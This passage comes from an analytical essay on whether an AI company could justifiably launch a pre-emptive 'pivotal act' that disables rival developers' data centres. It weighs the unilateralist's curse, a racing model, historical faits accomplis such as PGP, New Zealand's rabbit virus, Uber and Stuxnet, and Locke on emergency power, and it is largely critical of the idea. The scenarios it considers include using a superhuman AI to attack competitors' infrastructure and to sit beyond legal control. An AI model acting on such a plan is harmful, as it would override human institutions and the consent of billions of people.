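They sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February to check its accuracy. The department asked them to remove some technical material. They refused, but told the government that they would publish unless it promptly obtained a court order, which it did on 9 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the judge reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would violate the freedom of the press, an error people could later correct, while wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear annihilation. He proposed mediation,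 and when the two sides did not agree to it, he banned publication of the technical parts. He added that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" held opposite opinions.

The ban failed anyway. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, physicists sent a senator a letter listing published sources that revealed the secret, and seven newspapers printed the letter. Another newspaper published a letter by a private citizen who had worked out the design. The government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November.

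The magazine showed its plan to the people most likely to object, so it wasn't acting pre-emptively. A court stopped it within ten days, but stopping one publisher achieved little while others could reveal the same information.

The rabbits are the clearest example of harm. Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, had 24 rabbits shipped from England in 1859, mainly to hunt. Bostrom and colleagues say that many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not done so. But Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) report in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* that people had been bringing rabbits to Australia since 1788, though these were mostly domestic animals and had either died out or stayed near where they were released.

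The genetic evidence supports the traditional story that Austin's rabbits started the invasion. Of 62 rabbits sampled across mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single closely related group, which Alves and colleagues traced to the part of England where Austin was born. They think the group's wild ancestry made it better suited to the Australian countryside. Within 50 years these rabbits had spread over an area 13 times as large as the species' native range, and rabbits now cost Australian agriculture about $200 million a year.

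In the model, everyone judges the same step, which has one true value. In Australia, many people released rabbits in what looked like the same step, and this was harmless for 70 years until someone released a different kind of rabbit. A developer that points to a long record of safe AI releases has a similar problem, because the system it plans to use in an attack may differ from the earlier ones in the way that matters.

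### Does society already deal with this?

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions already manage the problem in most areas. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016), he gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. Even though many others are searching and the most promising result is probably a fluke, the researcher should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs.

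Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and says that future AI fits all three categories. His argument also gives developers a reason not to take others by surprise. The drug researcher can safely be optimistic because other people will check the result before it can do much harm, but a pre-emptive strategy works only if nobody has the chance to check it first.

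A more hostile objection is that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people already face plenty of pressure not to act, including loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding a better way to do things, and that a general principle of conformity would be one more obstacle to progress. His examples of people who did good by defying others include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. When a step is dangerous, he wants critics to make specific arguments about the harm.

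Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is not at all clear that the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church.

They offer several explanations. People may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Scholars may once have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance. If AI companies are still too timid, removing that bias could make things worse, but they don't seem timid, since they compete to release new models every few weeks. Or humanity may have been lucky. Inventors who ignored the doubters were in effect all assuming that new knowledge would be good for people, which may have been unwise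 even if it turned out well.

Hornbein's examples also differ from the model, which assumes that everyone involved means well. As a commenter on his essay points out, the people who opposed Galileo or wanted to keep the Pentagon Papers secret were not all well-meaning judges of the common good, and slaveholders certainly weren't. Their disagreement was therefore poor evidence that the actions they opposed were harmful. A developer could say the same about reckless competitors and might be right, but it would also be acting against the judgement of many people who have no stake in those companies.

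Hornbein is right that the curse can't replace an argument about a particular step, but the curse does affect how strong that argument has to be when a mistake would be irreversible. Most of his heroes could have been wrong without endangering humanity.

### When one actor can block a good step

The same problem occurs in reverse if everybody has to agree. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he has to stay in the underworld. They also mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions.

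When every party has a veto, the most pessimistic judge decides. If five countries can each veto a treaty with a true value of +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. This is a good argument against asking for unanimous permission, and a supporter of acting first could use it to argue that consultation is hopeless.

But a developer that consults others doesn't have to give each of them a veto. A majority vote among five parties would wrongly reject the treaty only about 3% of the time, the same as its chance of wrongly approving a treaty worth −1. The harder problem is that majority decisions don't bind sovereign states that refuse to accept them, and some vetoes aren't honest mistakes.

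### Errors that AI companies share

The model's assumption of independent errors is doubtful for AI companies. They train their systems in similar ways, use many of the same safety tests and hire from the same small group of researchers. If a test fails to detect deception, it may mislead all of them at once.

Experts working separately can all miss the same thing for a long time. According to Warren's ruling, French physicists studying nuclear chain reactions in the late 1930s did not fully account for the fact that neutrons released by one fission could cause more fissions. This is the essence of a chain reaction, yet nuclear physicists everywhere overlooked the mistake for about a year.

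Shared errors weaken the curse but also make consultation less useful. The table shows both effects for five developers and a true value of −1. In the middle row, half of the variation in each developer's error is shared by all five.

| Errors | Somebody acts | Average estimate above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 1% |
| Half shared | 41% | 10% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% |

If all five judges always make the same error, consulting all of them is no better than consulting one. Similarly, a commenter on Hornbein's essay argues that if 90% of people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is worth about as much as the guru's opinion alone. The commenter recommends that people think for themselves but act on the group's judgement, which also seems sensible for AI companies. The companies would learn more from outside evaluators with different methods than from each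 other.

A shared bias towards optimism would be worse than shared random errors. If all five developers overestimated the step's value by 0.5 on top of their independent errors, the chance that at least one acted would rise from 58% to 84%. Averaging their estimates would not remove the bias, and the average would be above zero 13% of the time.

### When developers also want to win

Real developers have money and power at stake as well as the common good. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a model in which two self-interested actors race to deploy AGI. If either system is unsafe, both actors suffer the same catastrophe.

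For example, suppose two developers each have a system with a 60% chance of being safe. The first to deploy loses 1 by deploying and gains 10 if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and each developer loses 100. A developer that deploys first can expect 6 from the prize, minus 40 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for deploying, which makes −35. If it lets its rival go first, it faces the same risk and gets no prize, so it can expect −40. It therefore deploys, even though it expects a large loss. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change this decision, because it would lower both figures equally.

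Now suppose the developer thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 50%. Letting the rival go first is now worth −50, so the advantage of deploying first grows from 5 to 15. The paper calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". This premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developer most afraid of unsafe AI may also be the most eager to race.

The saviour premium is a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, although the paper describes it as a formal version of the curse. The curse comes from having several independent judges, while the saviour premium needs only one developer that trusts itself more than its rival. The two problems can make each other worse. The paper reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as showing that each believes his own company is better at safety than its competitors. At most one of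 them can be right, so at least two would be racing partly because of a mistake.

The calculation also assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the developer doesn't. If both wait, neither suffers the catastrophe and both get zero, which is far better than −35. To wait, though, they would need an agreement that both could verify.

### How many developers count

A supporter of acting first could object that the curse requires several actors, while only one developer can have the large lead that a pre-emptive attack requires. With a single developer, the chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1 is 16% rather than 58%.

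This point is reasonable if the first developer's decision is final. But if the leader decides not to attack, it may later lose its lead to another developer, which then has to make the same choice. If five developers get the opportunity one after another and judge it independently, the chance that one of them acts is again 58%. A single company can create the same problem by repeating an unreliable safety test after every small change to its system and attacking as soon as the system passes, because it then acts on the most favourable result.

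The leading developer may also be unusually optimistic. A company that thinks powerful AI is too dangerous to build will not be the first to build it, and a company that disapproves of attacking others will not prepare to do so. The developer most able to attack is therefore likely to be one that has underestimated the danger.

The model can't show whether a particular attack would be good or bad. It also assumes that the step is worth the same whoever takes it, which is wrong if one company's AI is safe and another's isn't. A developer with much better evidence than everyone else could be right to trust its own judgement. Believing that it is the careful one isn't enough, because, as Dai pointed out, almost any developer can convince itself of that.

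The same reasoning applies to the careless projects that the attack is meant to stop. If five companies can each release a dangerous system, the most optimistic one may release it even if the other four correctly hold back. So the curse makes premise 1 more worrying and premise 5 harder to believe. This supports Critch's view that the power to shut down dangerous AI shouldn't belong to a single company.

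## Whether a finished deployment stays in place

Suppose the attack in the opening example works, and both competitors' data centres stop running. The world is safer only if they stay shut down for long enough to matter, which is premise 6 of the argument for moving first. No company has ever shut down its rivals' AI, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of changes that someone made without permission, after which everyone else had to decide whether reversing them was worth the effort. Some of these changes have lasted for decades, while others ended within months.

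### Land taken without asking

States have often seized territory by fait accompli. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016 in *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017). Over the same period, only 13 publicly declared threats persuaded another state to hand over territory.

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives the example of a criminal with a gun who wants a rich man's wallet. He can shoot the man and take it, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli. In 2014 Russia grabbed Crimea and bet that Ukraine and NATO would not fight to recover it.

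Seizing territory before others can respond often works. Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918 (28 if repeats are excluded), and only Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982 led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases.

These numbers make the strategy look safer than it is, because the count of 112 land grabs doesn't show how many of them lasted. Victims immediately try to recover the territory in about two-thirds of cases, holding back mostly when it isn't vital to them. When they do try, they usually succeed. Britain, for example, recaptured the Falklands in about ten weeks. Altman also points out that nuclear powers have fought each other only twice, over a disputed river island in 1969 and at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. At Kargil, Pakistani troops quietly occupied mountain posts on India's side of the line and lost them all within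 about three months.

Altman defines a fait accompli more narrowly than most writers on AI would, as a limited gain that one side takes in the hope that the other will relent. He says the method works only when the aims are limited. States seem to have learned this. According to Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his later book, large conquests have become rarer since 1945 while small seizures have continued.

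A plan to end everyone else's AI projects fits this definition badly. It would deprive other governments of something they may consider vital to their survival, while leaving them the armies, money and engineers to fight back. The developer would be demanding about as much as a conqueror does, without having defeated its opponents. So Altman's figures give little support to premise 6, and the high rate of successful reversals counts somewhat against it.

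Technology can be harder to take back than land, because it may spread to people and places that no government can search. Useful questions about each case are what the authorities knew, how fast they reacted, what made reversal difficult, and how it ended.

### Encryption released while a bill was pending

In early 1991, an anti-terrorism bill in the US Senate included a clause saying that communications systems should "permit the government to obtain the plain text contents" of private messages when the law authorised it. EFF's *Senate Bill 266* reproduces the text. The clause was only a non-binding "sense of Congress" declaration, but Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer who was writing an encryption program, took it as a sign that software like his would soon be illegal. Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private* quotes his later explanation that "we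 knew we had to change the facts on the ground."

Zimmermann missed five mortgage payments while finishing his program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). In June 1991 he sent it to two friends, who posted it online for anyone to use. Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalls asking for one posting to be labeled "US only" because he thought the label controlled where the file would go, but it was only advisory. Zimmermann (2021), in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, writes that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world but could not say so during the later criminal investigation, because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

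The government seems to have had no warning and reacted slowly. US Customs took an interest only after September 1992, when Zimmermann and volunteers from several countries released a second version for many kinds of computer and in about ten languages. Investigators then spent more than three years considering whether he had broken arms export law, which then covered strong encryption. They dropped the case in early 1996, and the export restrictions collapsed in 2000.

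By the time investigators looked into PGP, stopping it would have meant finding every copy on every continent. Even that might not have been enough, because the release included the source code. A retired National Security Agency official told Zimmermann in 2004 that this had particularly worried the agency, because the code would teach many other people to write such software. The investigation also gave the program a lot of publicity.

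The release of PGP in June 1991 was clearly irreversible, but it's much less clear that acting before Congress made the difference. The clause was non-binding and, according to *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996), was eventually defeated. A week before the release, Zimmermann also discovered that several big companies were backing another standard for encrypted email. He thought its encryption was weak, but he expected it to crush PGP and briefly considered not releasing his program. Some form of encrypted email was probably coming whatever he did.

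The political victory has not lasted as well as the software. In 2021 Zimmermann complained that Australia, Britain, the United States and other democracies were again opposing strong encryption, twenty years after its supporters thought they had won.

### The rabbit virus that officials had refused

A group of New Zealand farmers came closer to a planned pre-emptive strategy. Rabbits were stripping the South Island's dry grasslands, and farmers wanted to import rabbit calicivirus, which kills rabbits within days. Peter O'Hara, a senior official at the Ministry of Agriculture, refused permission on 2 July 1997, but by late August the virus was killing rabbits anyway.

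The government had reason to expect that farmers would import the virus illegally. According to New Zealand Geographic's *A virus to cure a plague*, the agriculture minister, Lockwood Smith, had discussed with O'Hara the likelihood that they would now do so. Smith didn't know that some farmers had begun making arrangements before the decision. The official review, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), called the illegal import "highly probable" and blamed years of policy for it.

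Until the late 1970s, the government paid 50–85% of the national cost of rabbit control. It then withdrew almost all of this money. By 1991–92, nearly three-quarters of the farms in severely infested areas were running cash deficits. Ministers meanwhile told farmers they needed a biological control, and funded research on this one for more than six years.

O'Hara's reasons for refusing probably made his decision harder for farmers to accept. He objected that scientists understood the disease poorly, that it might not work well in New Zealand, and that the applicants' plan for managing it was inadequate. He concluded that the risks to people and other species were not in themselves grounds for keeping the virus out. The Commissioner notes that officials had approved other biological controls without knowing how well they would work, so farmers could easily think they were being held to a special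 standard. However, O'Hara's reasons can't have motivated people who had already decided to act.

Researchers had recommended infecting some rabbits and letting the disease spread naturally, but the farmers wanted to infect as many as possible before anyone noticed. They bred the virus in captured rabbits, liquefied the organs in kitchen blenders, and put the mixture on carrots and oats. Donald Young, on whose farm officials first found the disease, built a centrifuge in his woolshed from plastic pipe and a grinder.

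Within days of inspectors finding dead rabbits, the ministry restricted movements from four farms, and police set up roadblocks to search cars for rabbit remains. But the Otago Daily Times' *1997* (1997) reported that staff were already saying in private that they could not eradicate the virus. It was spreading over a large area, both by itself and through farmers who should have been helping the ministry contain it.

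New Zealand then changed its law to accept the virus's presence. On 3 December, 154 days after the refusal, the ministry's acting chief technical officer gave everyone in the country permission to spread the virus to wild rabbits (Bayvel, 1997, *Notice Permitting Certain Actions in Relation to RCD*). The following March, Parliament declared in the *Biosecurity (Rabbit Calicivirus) Amendment Act 1998* that the virus had been legally established since 24 September 1997. Anyone convicted of importing it could have gone to prison for five years. More than a decade later, after a reporter assured them that there would be no legal consequences, several farmers told New Zealand Geographic what they had done.

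### Smuggled seeds

Farmers in India and Brazil did something similar with genetically modified crops. In 2001 Indian regulators discovered that growers in Gujarat had planted thousands of hectares of cotton carrying a gene that kills bollworms, a major pest. India had not approved any cotton with this gene. A company still testing its own version in official trials noticed the plants and complained.

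The national biotechnology committee ordered the authorities to destroy the crop. But bollworms had ruined much of the ordinary cotton that year, and the illegal plants nearby were healthy. The state government was unwilling to burn the only good harvest many farmers had, and most of the cotton went to market. In March 2002 India approved three varieties from the company that had complained. The unapproved seed kept spreading because farmers and small seed dealers could breed more of it.

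Brazil's case took longer and involved little secrecy. A lawsuit had blocked commercial planting of herbicide-resistant soy since 1998. Argentina allowed the crop, so farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, brought seed across the border and saved some of each harvest to plant again. Officials knew about this for years. By 2003 most of the state's soy was probably illegal, and enforcing the ban would have destroyed a large part of the local economy. In March of that year, President Lula's government issued a decree that let farmers sell the harvest, and in September it issued another that let them plant again. A 2005 law made the permission permanent.

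The Brazilian farmers each broke the law on a small scale, and together they became too numerous to punish. They did this without a single plan or a moment of surprise.

### Uber and growing too big to ban

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses that term for building a company whose plans depend heavily on getting the law changed. Its examples include Airbnb, Tesla and Uber. Some of these companies enter a market quickly, operate where the law is unclear, and try to become too big to ban before regulators can respond. If officials do act, the companies ask their users to complain.

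In October 2010, a few months after Uber launched in San Francisco as UberCab, city and state regulators ordered it to stop. It dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. Almost three years later, California created a new legal category for companies like it. In 2015, when New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of cars, Uber added a feature to its app that showed riders the long waits they could expect under his plan. The city dropped the idea within weeks.

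The authorities in these cases knew exactly what was happening, since anyone could download the app, but they had no easy way to stop it. Officials could fine drivers one at a time, but every fine angered somebody who was earning money from Uber, and a ban would have angered all the riders as well. Pollman and Barry observe that Uber used its support among drivers and riders to put pressure on politicians.

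Uber's strategy worked better in some places than others. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a city rule requiring fingerprint checks on drivers. Uber left, then returned a year later when the state legislature overrode the city. New York imposed a limit on new ride-hailing cars in 2018. Britain's highest court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter examined Uber's fights in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and found that they didn't match existing models of how regulation works.

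Uber kept operating, but often on different terms from those it started with. It could accept a new fee or a background check and still run a taxi business. A developer planning a pivotal act would have less room to compromise, because a plan to stop all dangerous AI projects fails if the settlement lets even a few of them restart.

### Releases that governments stopped or punished

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, published files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol made mostly with a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told him to take them down while it considered whether he had broken the rules on arms exports, which investigators had also used against Zimmermann. He complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

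The legal dispute is in some ways still unresolved. Wilson sued, and in 2018 the government settled, agreeing to let him publish. Several states then sued, and a judge blocked the settlement hours before it was due to take effect. Later rules moved most such files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post certain gun files openly online. The government therefore regained some control over lawful publication, though it never got the files back. It also reacted within days, compared with more than a year for PGP, partly because Wilson had been publicising his project since 2012.

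He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of two embryos to make them resistant to HIV without announcing it beforehand, though a few foreign scientists knew of his plans. The experiment became public in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. The Chinese authorities ordered him to stop within days, and scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment. A third edited child was born the next year. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

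Nobody can undo the births of the three children or the changes to their genes. But if He Jiankui hoped that his success would lead others to accept editing embryos, he failed. Anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment would need a fertility clinic, trained embryologists and willing parents, all of which a government can find. He also had no large group of satisfied users to defend him. The parents had little to gain, because doctors can already help HIV-positive men have uninfected children without editing genes.

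In 2022, the American start-up Make Sunsets released two balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California without asking the Mexican government. They carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, which can form droplets high in the atmosphere that reflect sunlight. The company sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. About three weeks after *MIT Technology Review* reported the flights that December, Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments. The company moved its launches to the United States.

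The effect of those flights could not have lasted in any case, because sulphur dioxide stays in the upper atmosphere for only a year or two. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put more than ten million tonnes of it there and cooled the planet by about half a degree. Anyone who wanted to cool the Earth this way would have to keep flying for decades, and a government could end the cooling by grounding the planes.

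Facebook's digital currency, Libra, never launched. The company announced it in June 2019 and planned to start the following year, with partners including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. On the day of the announcement, the chair of the relevant US House committee asked Facebook to halt the project. In September, France's finance minister said he would not allow Libra in Europe. By mid-October, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all left. Facebook and the remaining members scaled the plan down and renamed it Diem, but American regulators still would not let it proceed, and the group sold the project's assets in early 2022.

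Facebook had more than two billion users, far more than Uber had when it fought New York. But none of Facebook's users had a Libra account yet, so they would lose nothing if regulators blocked Libra.

### What the lasting cases had in common

The table compares the nine cases.

| Case | Could others copy or spread it? | Visible beneficiaries | Cost of enforcement | Warning to the authorities | Result |
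|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Very easily | Growing number of users | Very high | None | Export rules collapsed after nine years |
| Rabbit virus | It spread by itself | Farmers | Very high | General warning, no details | Legal within five months |
| Gujarat cotton | Yes, by breeding seed | Cotton growers | High | None | India approved similar cotton |
| Brazilian soy | Yes, by saving seed | Soy growers | High | Years of open planting | Legal by decree, then by law |
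| Uber | Slowly | Riders and drivers | High once popular | Operated openly | Mostly legal, with new rules |
| Liberator | Very easily | Few | Low for one site, very high for copies | Publicity since 2012 | Files remain, with a long legal dispute |
| Edited embryos | Only with a clinic | Almost none | Low | None to the government | Prison and a new law |
| Make Sunsets | Yes, on a tiny scale | Few | Low | None to Mexico | Mexico announced a ban |
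| Libra | No, it needed partners | None yet | Low | About a year | Never launched |

Copying explains much of why some deployments stay in place. Once thousands of people have a file, a seed or a virus, punishing the person who released it doesn't bring it back. But copying alone did not win legal acceptance. The files for the Liberator, a 3D-printed plastic pistol, were as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP, yet courts and regulators kept fighting over them for years. PGP had the support of ordinary users, businesses that needed encryption, and human rights groups, while few people depended on the Liberator, which might break after a few shots.

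Visible beneficiaries seem to make governments give way. To enforce the law in Gujarat, an official would have had to burn a healthy crop in front of the family that planted it. In Shenzhen, the police could stop the whole programme by dealing with one scientist and his team.

Surprise mattered less than supporters of acting first might expect. Brazil legalized genetically modified soy after everybody had known about it for years, and Uber advertised its service openly. The edited embryos took the government completely by surprise, and the case ended with a prison sentence. Surprise seems to help mainly in the short period before a change has spread or found supporters. The New Zealand farmers needed perhaps a few weeks of surprise. Libra had no such period, because Facebook announced it a year early and regulators could press each partner separately.

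Nine cases can't establish any of this firmly, since they differ in country, decade and most other ways. It is also hard to tell how much each factor contributed, because a technology that many people can copy tends to gain many beneficiaries and become expensive to police.

### Lasting is different from doing good

A change can be impossible to undo and still be a mistake. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia have lasted since 1859.

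The rabbit virus had mixed effects. Parkes, Norbury and colleagues (2002), in *Epidemiology of rabbit haemorrhagic disease (RHD) in the South Island, New Zealand*, found that it had cut rabbit numbers by more than 90% in many of the places where they had been highest, and by about half where there had been fewer rabbits. In some areas the virus had no effect on numbers, and in the worst case more than 80% of the surviving rabbits had antibodies to it.

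The farmers' hurry may have caused part of that failure. An immunologist at the University of Otago warned in the first week that they had released the virus in the wrong season. Jack Craw, a biosecurity manager in Auckland, later told the NZ Herald that the release "wasn't done well" and had in some cases only made rabbits immune. Te Ara's *Rabbits*, an entry in the national encyclopedia, says that by 2007 there were signs of growing immunity and some farmers had gone back to poison. The virus also killed pet rabbits, and vets still advise owners to vaccinate. Many farmers would answer, with some justification, that O'Hara's alternative was no virus at all, and the virus remained the main check on wild rabbits for about two decades. But a legal release in the right season might have worked better, and the illegal release made it impossible to test that.

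Legalisation isn't good evidence of success either. New Zealand's officials permitted the virus because they couldn't remove it, and Brazil's government legalised a harvest it couldn't realistically destroy. Both decisions show that enforcement was impractical, but not that the original refusal was wrong.

The case that PGP did good is stronger. Zimmermann says it helped evacuate 8,000 civilians during the Kosovo war and protected witnesses in Guatemala from the army. In his Senate testimony, he admitted that encryption also helps criminals hide their activities, though he thought most people outside government expected the net result to be positive. Most people who shop or bank online would probably agree, but police who can't read the data on an encrypted phone might not.

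*Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) makes a broader defence of companies such as Uber, arguing that their lawbreaking can create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. The argument has some merit, because before Uber a city council could only guess how many people wanted a cheaper and more convenient taxi, and afterwards it could count them. But the people who lost out were easier to overlook, because taxi drivers whose expensive licences had lost most of their value did not appear in the app.

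Feedback is useful only if people can act on it, though. New York could watch the traffic for three years, change its mind and limit the cars. A pre-emptive strategy is designed to prevent such a reversal, so the public would get feedback only when it could no longer use it.

### Why these cases say little about stopping rivals

This history probably makes acting alone look more successful than it is. People remember PGP because it spread. An encryption tool released in 1991 that nobody used, or that police quietly shut down, would probably have been forgotten, as would smuggled organisms that died in somebody's field. A developer that concluded from these cases that bold releases usually last would be relying on a sample made up mostly of releases that lasted.

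Few of these people were trying to reduce a danger to the world, either. The soy growers wanted cheaper weed control, Uber wanted customers, and the New Zealand farmers were mainly trying to stay in business. Zimmermann did want to protect people from their governments, and Make Sunsets says it wants to slow global warming. When thousands of people profit from a change or need it to stay in business, they have a reason to keep it going without encouragement. A safety measure may not have that support, especially if the danger it prevents never becomes visible.

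The most important difference is that nearly all the lasting cases involved spreading a technology, while a pivotal act of the kind discussed here would keep other people from having one. If 10,000 people have copies of a program and the police delete 99.9% of them, the ten remaining copies are enough to replace all the others in an afternoon. A developer that disabled 99.9% of 10,000 computer clusters capable of training a dangerous AI would also leave ten working. Those ten would still be a danger, because the argument for the attack was that a single careless project could cause a catastrophe.

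The other advantages would also become disadvantages after a pivotal act. When Uber arrived in a city, thousands of people gained something they would fight to keep. An attack on data centres would leave thousands of customers and investors, and several governments, wanting back what they had lost. Anyone it saved from a catastrophe would have no way of knowing. In the earlier cases, governments had to pay for enforcement every year until they gave up, but here the developer would have to do the enforcing, against everyone who could buy or build chips.

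Stuxnet, a secret attack on a rival's equipment, is a closer comparison than anything in the table. Around 2009 and 2010, this computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Iran replaced the machines within months and went on enriching. Security researchers found the worm in 2010 and published detailed analyses of it, so the attack would have been much harder to repeat.

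A supporter of acting first could say that a superhuman AI would do better than Stuxnet, because it could find new weaknesses as fast as its opponents fixed the old ones. The company in the opening example is counting on this when it plans to attack again whenever its competitors restart. Premise 6 might then be true, but the attack would no longer be a finished deployment. Its effect would last only as long as the company kept its lead, its AI stayed under control, and nobody arrested the staff or cut off their electricity.

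## Whether a developer may act for everyone

If all six premises were true, the company in the opening example could save the world by attacking its competitors. It would still be committing a crime and changing the future of billions of people who had never heard of the plan. The moral condition is that the company is morally permitted to do this anyway. One of the best-known defences of breaking the law in an emergency comes from the English philosopher John Locke, in a chapter of *Second Treatise of Government* (1689).

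### Locke on acting without the law

Locke defines prerogative as the power to do what one judges best for the public where the law gives no instructions, "and sometimes even against it". He says a government needs this power because lawmakers can't foresee every accident and a legislature usually has too many members to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar complaint about slowness, comparing political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

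Locke gives the example of a house fire, where somebody may have to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames from spreading, and a law that strictly protected that house would do harm. The company could say that its own case is easier to justify because its competitors, unlike the neighbour, are causing the danger.

But Locke gives prerogative to rulers, who already hold power in trust for the people, and nobody has given an AI company such a trust. The company is closer to a private person who pulls down the house. Locke says that such a person may have broken the law by an action that deserves "reward and pardon", and he wants the ruler to be able to pardon them. A pardon means something only if the ruler could also have refused it. Unlike someone who demolishes a house, a company that had just shown it could disable any data centre in the world might no longer have to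 obey the law.

### The usual conditions

People usually expect an emergency action to be necessary, proportionate, temporary and open to judgement afterwards. Locke's chapter gives some support to all four conditions, though he doesn't list them.

The attack is necessary only if a careless project could cause a catastrophe (premise 1) and no institution could stop it in time (premise 4).

Proportionality is harder to judge. Neighbours who pull down a house to stop a fire leave the rest of the street standing. The company would attack only two competitors, but a full pivotal act would shut down every project that might one day become dangerous, including many whose owners had done nothing careless. Someone who expects human extinction could call even this proportionate, since almost any damage is smaller than extinction. The condition then rules out very little, because whether an act counts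 as proportionate depends on the company's own estimate of the danger.

Locke lets a ruler act where the law gives no direction, but only "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled to provide for it". A legislature can meet within days, but a shutdown of dangerous AI has to last until somebody solves alignment, which may take decades. By that limit, the company would have to hand over the decision long before the danger had passed.

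Suppose it does, and the legislature votes to let the competitors restart. If the company obeys, the shutdown ends and premise 6 is false. If it refuses and attacks again, it is governing rather than responding to an emergency. So the company can meet the last two conditions only if it is prepared to let its work be undone, which is incompatible with a plan to permanently change who holds power over AI.

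A smaller plan might be better. The company could disable the two competing projects for 90 days, tell its government within the hour, surrender its system and its staff, and accept whatever the legislature and the courts decided. This would still be illegal, and it could start a war if a competitor were abroad, but other people would make the final decision. It would help only if institutions were slow to act rather than unwilling, because an unwilling government would let the competitors rebuild.

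Locke also asks who should judge whether a ruler has used prerogative properly. He answers that if the ruler decides when the legislature meets, there is "no judge on earth", and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resistance. He didn't think this would lead to constant disorder, because he expected people to rebel only when a majority felt the harm and were tired of it.

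### The same shutdown by three different actors

Suppose somebody shuts down every dangerous AI project in the world. Nobody dies, ordinary computers keep working, and the chance of human extinction falls from 20% to 10%. In one version, a company does this in secret. In another, the elected US government does it after a vote in Congress. In a third, an international body does it under a treaty that 120 countries have ratified.

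A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would say that all three did equally well, because each saved 800 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. Anyone who would prefer no shutdown to one by the wrong organisation is putting procedure above those lives.

Most people would probably still find the company's version the most alarming. Part of their worry is about results, which a consequentialist can take into account. The company will still have its system next year, and voters can't remove its directors, whereas a government faces elections and a treaty body answers to its members. But suppose each actor destroys its system the next day and nobody ever uses such a power again. If the company's version still seems worse, the remaining objection must be about consent.

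One objection is that people are entitled to a say in risks to their own lives. The company decides both for people who would accept a higher chance of extinction in return for medicines that might save their children and for people who would have banned advanced AI years ago. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues more broadly that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such a technology at all, and that nobody voted for it. This broader objection applies to the careful company as well as to its competitors, because it had already built the same kind of system before it considered attacking them.

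None of the three actors has everyone's consent. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. A treaty among 120 countries would leave out many others, and some of its signatories would be dictatorships. The treaty body still comes closest, because far more people would have a representative who had agreed to the shutdown and could later propose changing it. It would also better satisfy the principle of conformity, since no single optimist could decide for everyone.

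Amodei seems to prefer joint oversight to control by one company or one government. Lovely quotes a September 2026 interview in which CBS asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would, "to the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse it as easily as one company. But he was unsure about "handing over", and spoke of joint oversight that would take years to arrange. Lovely objects that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

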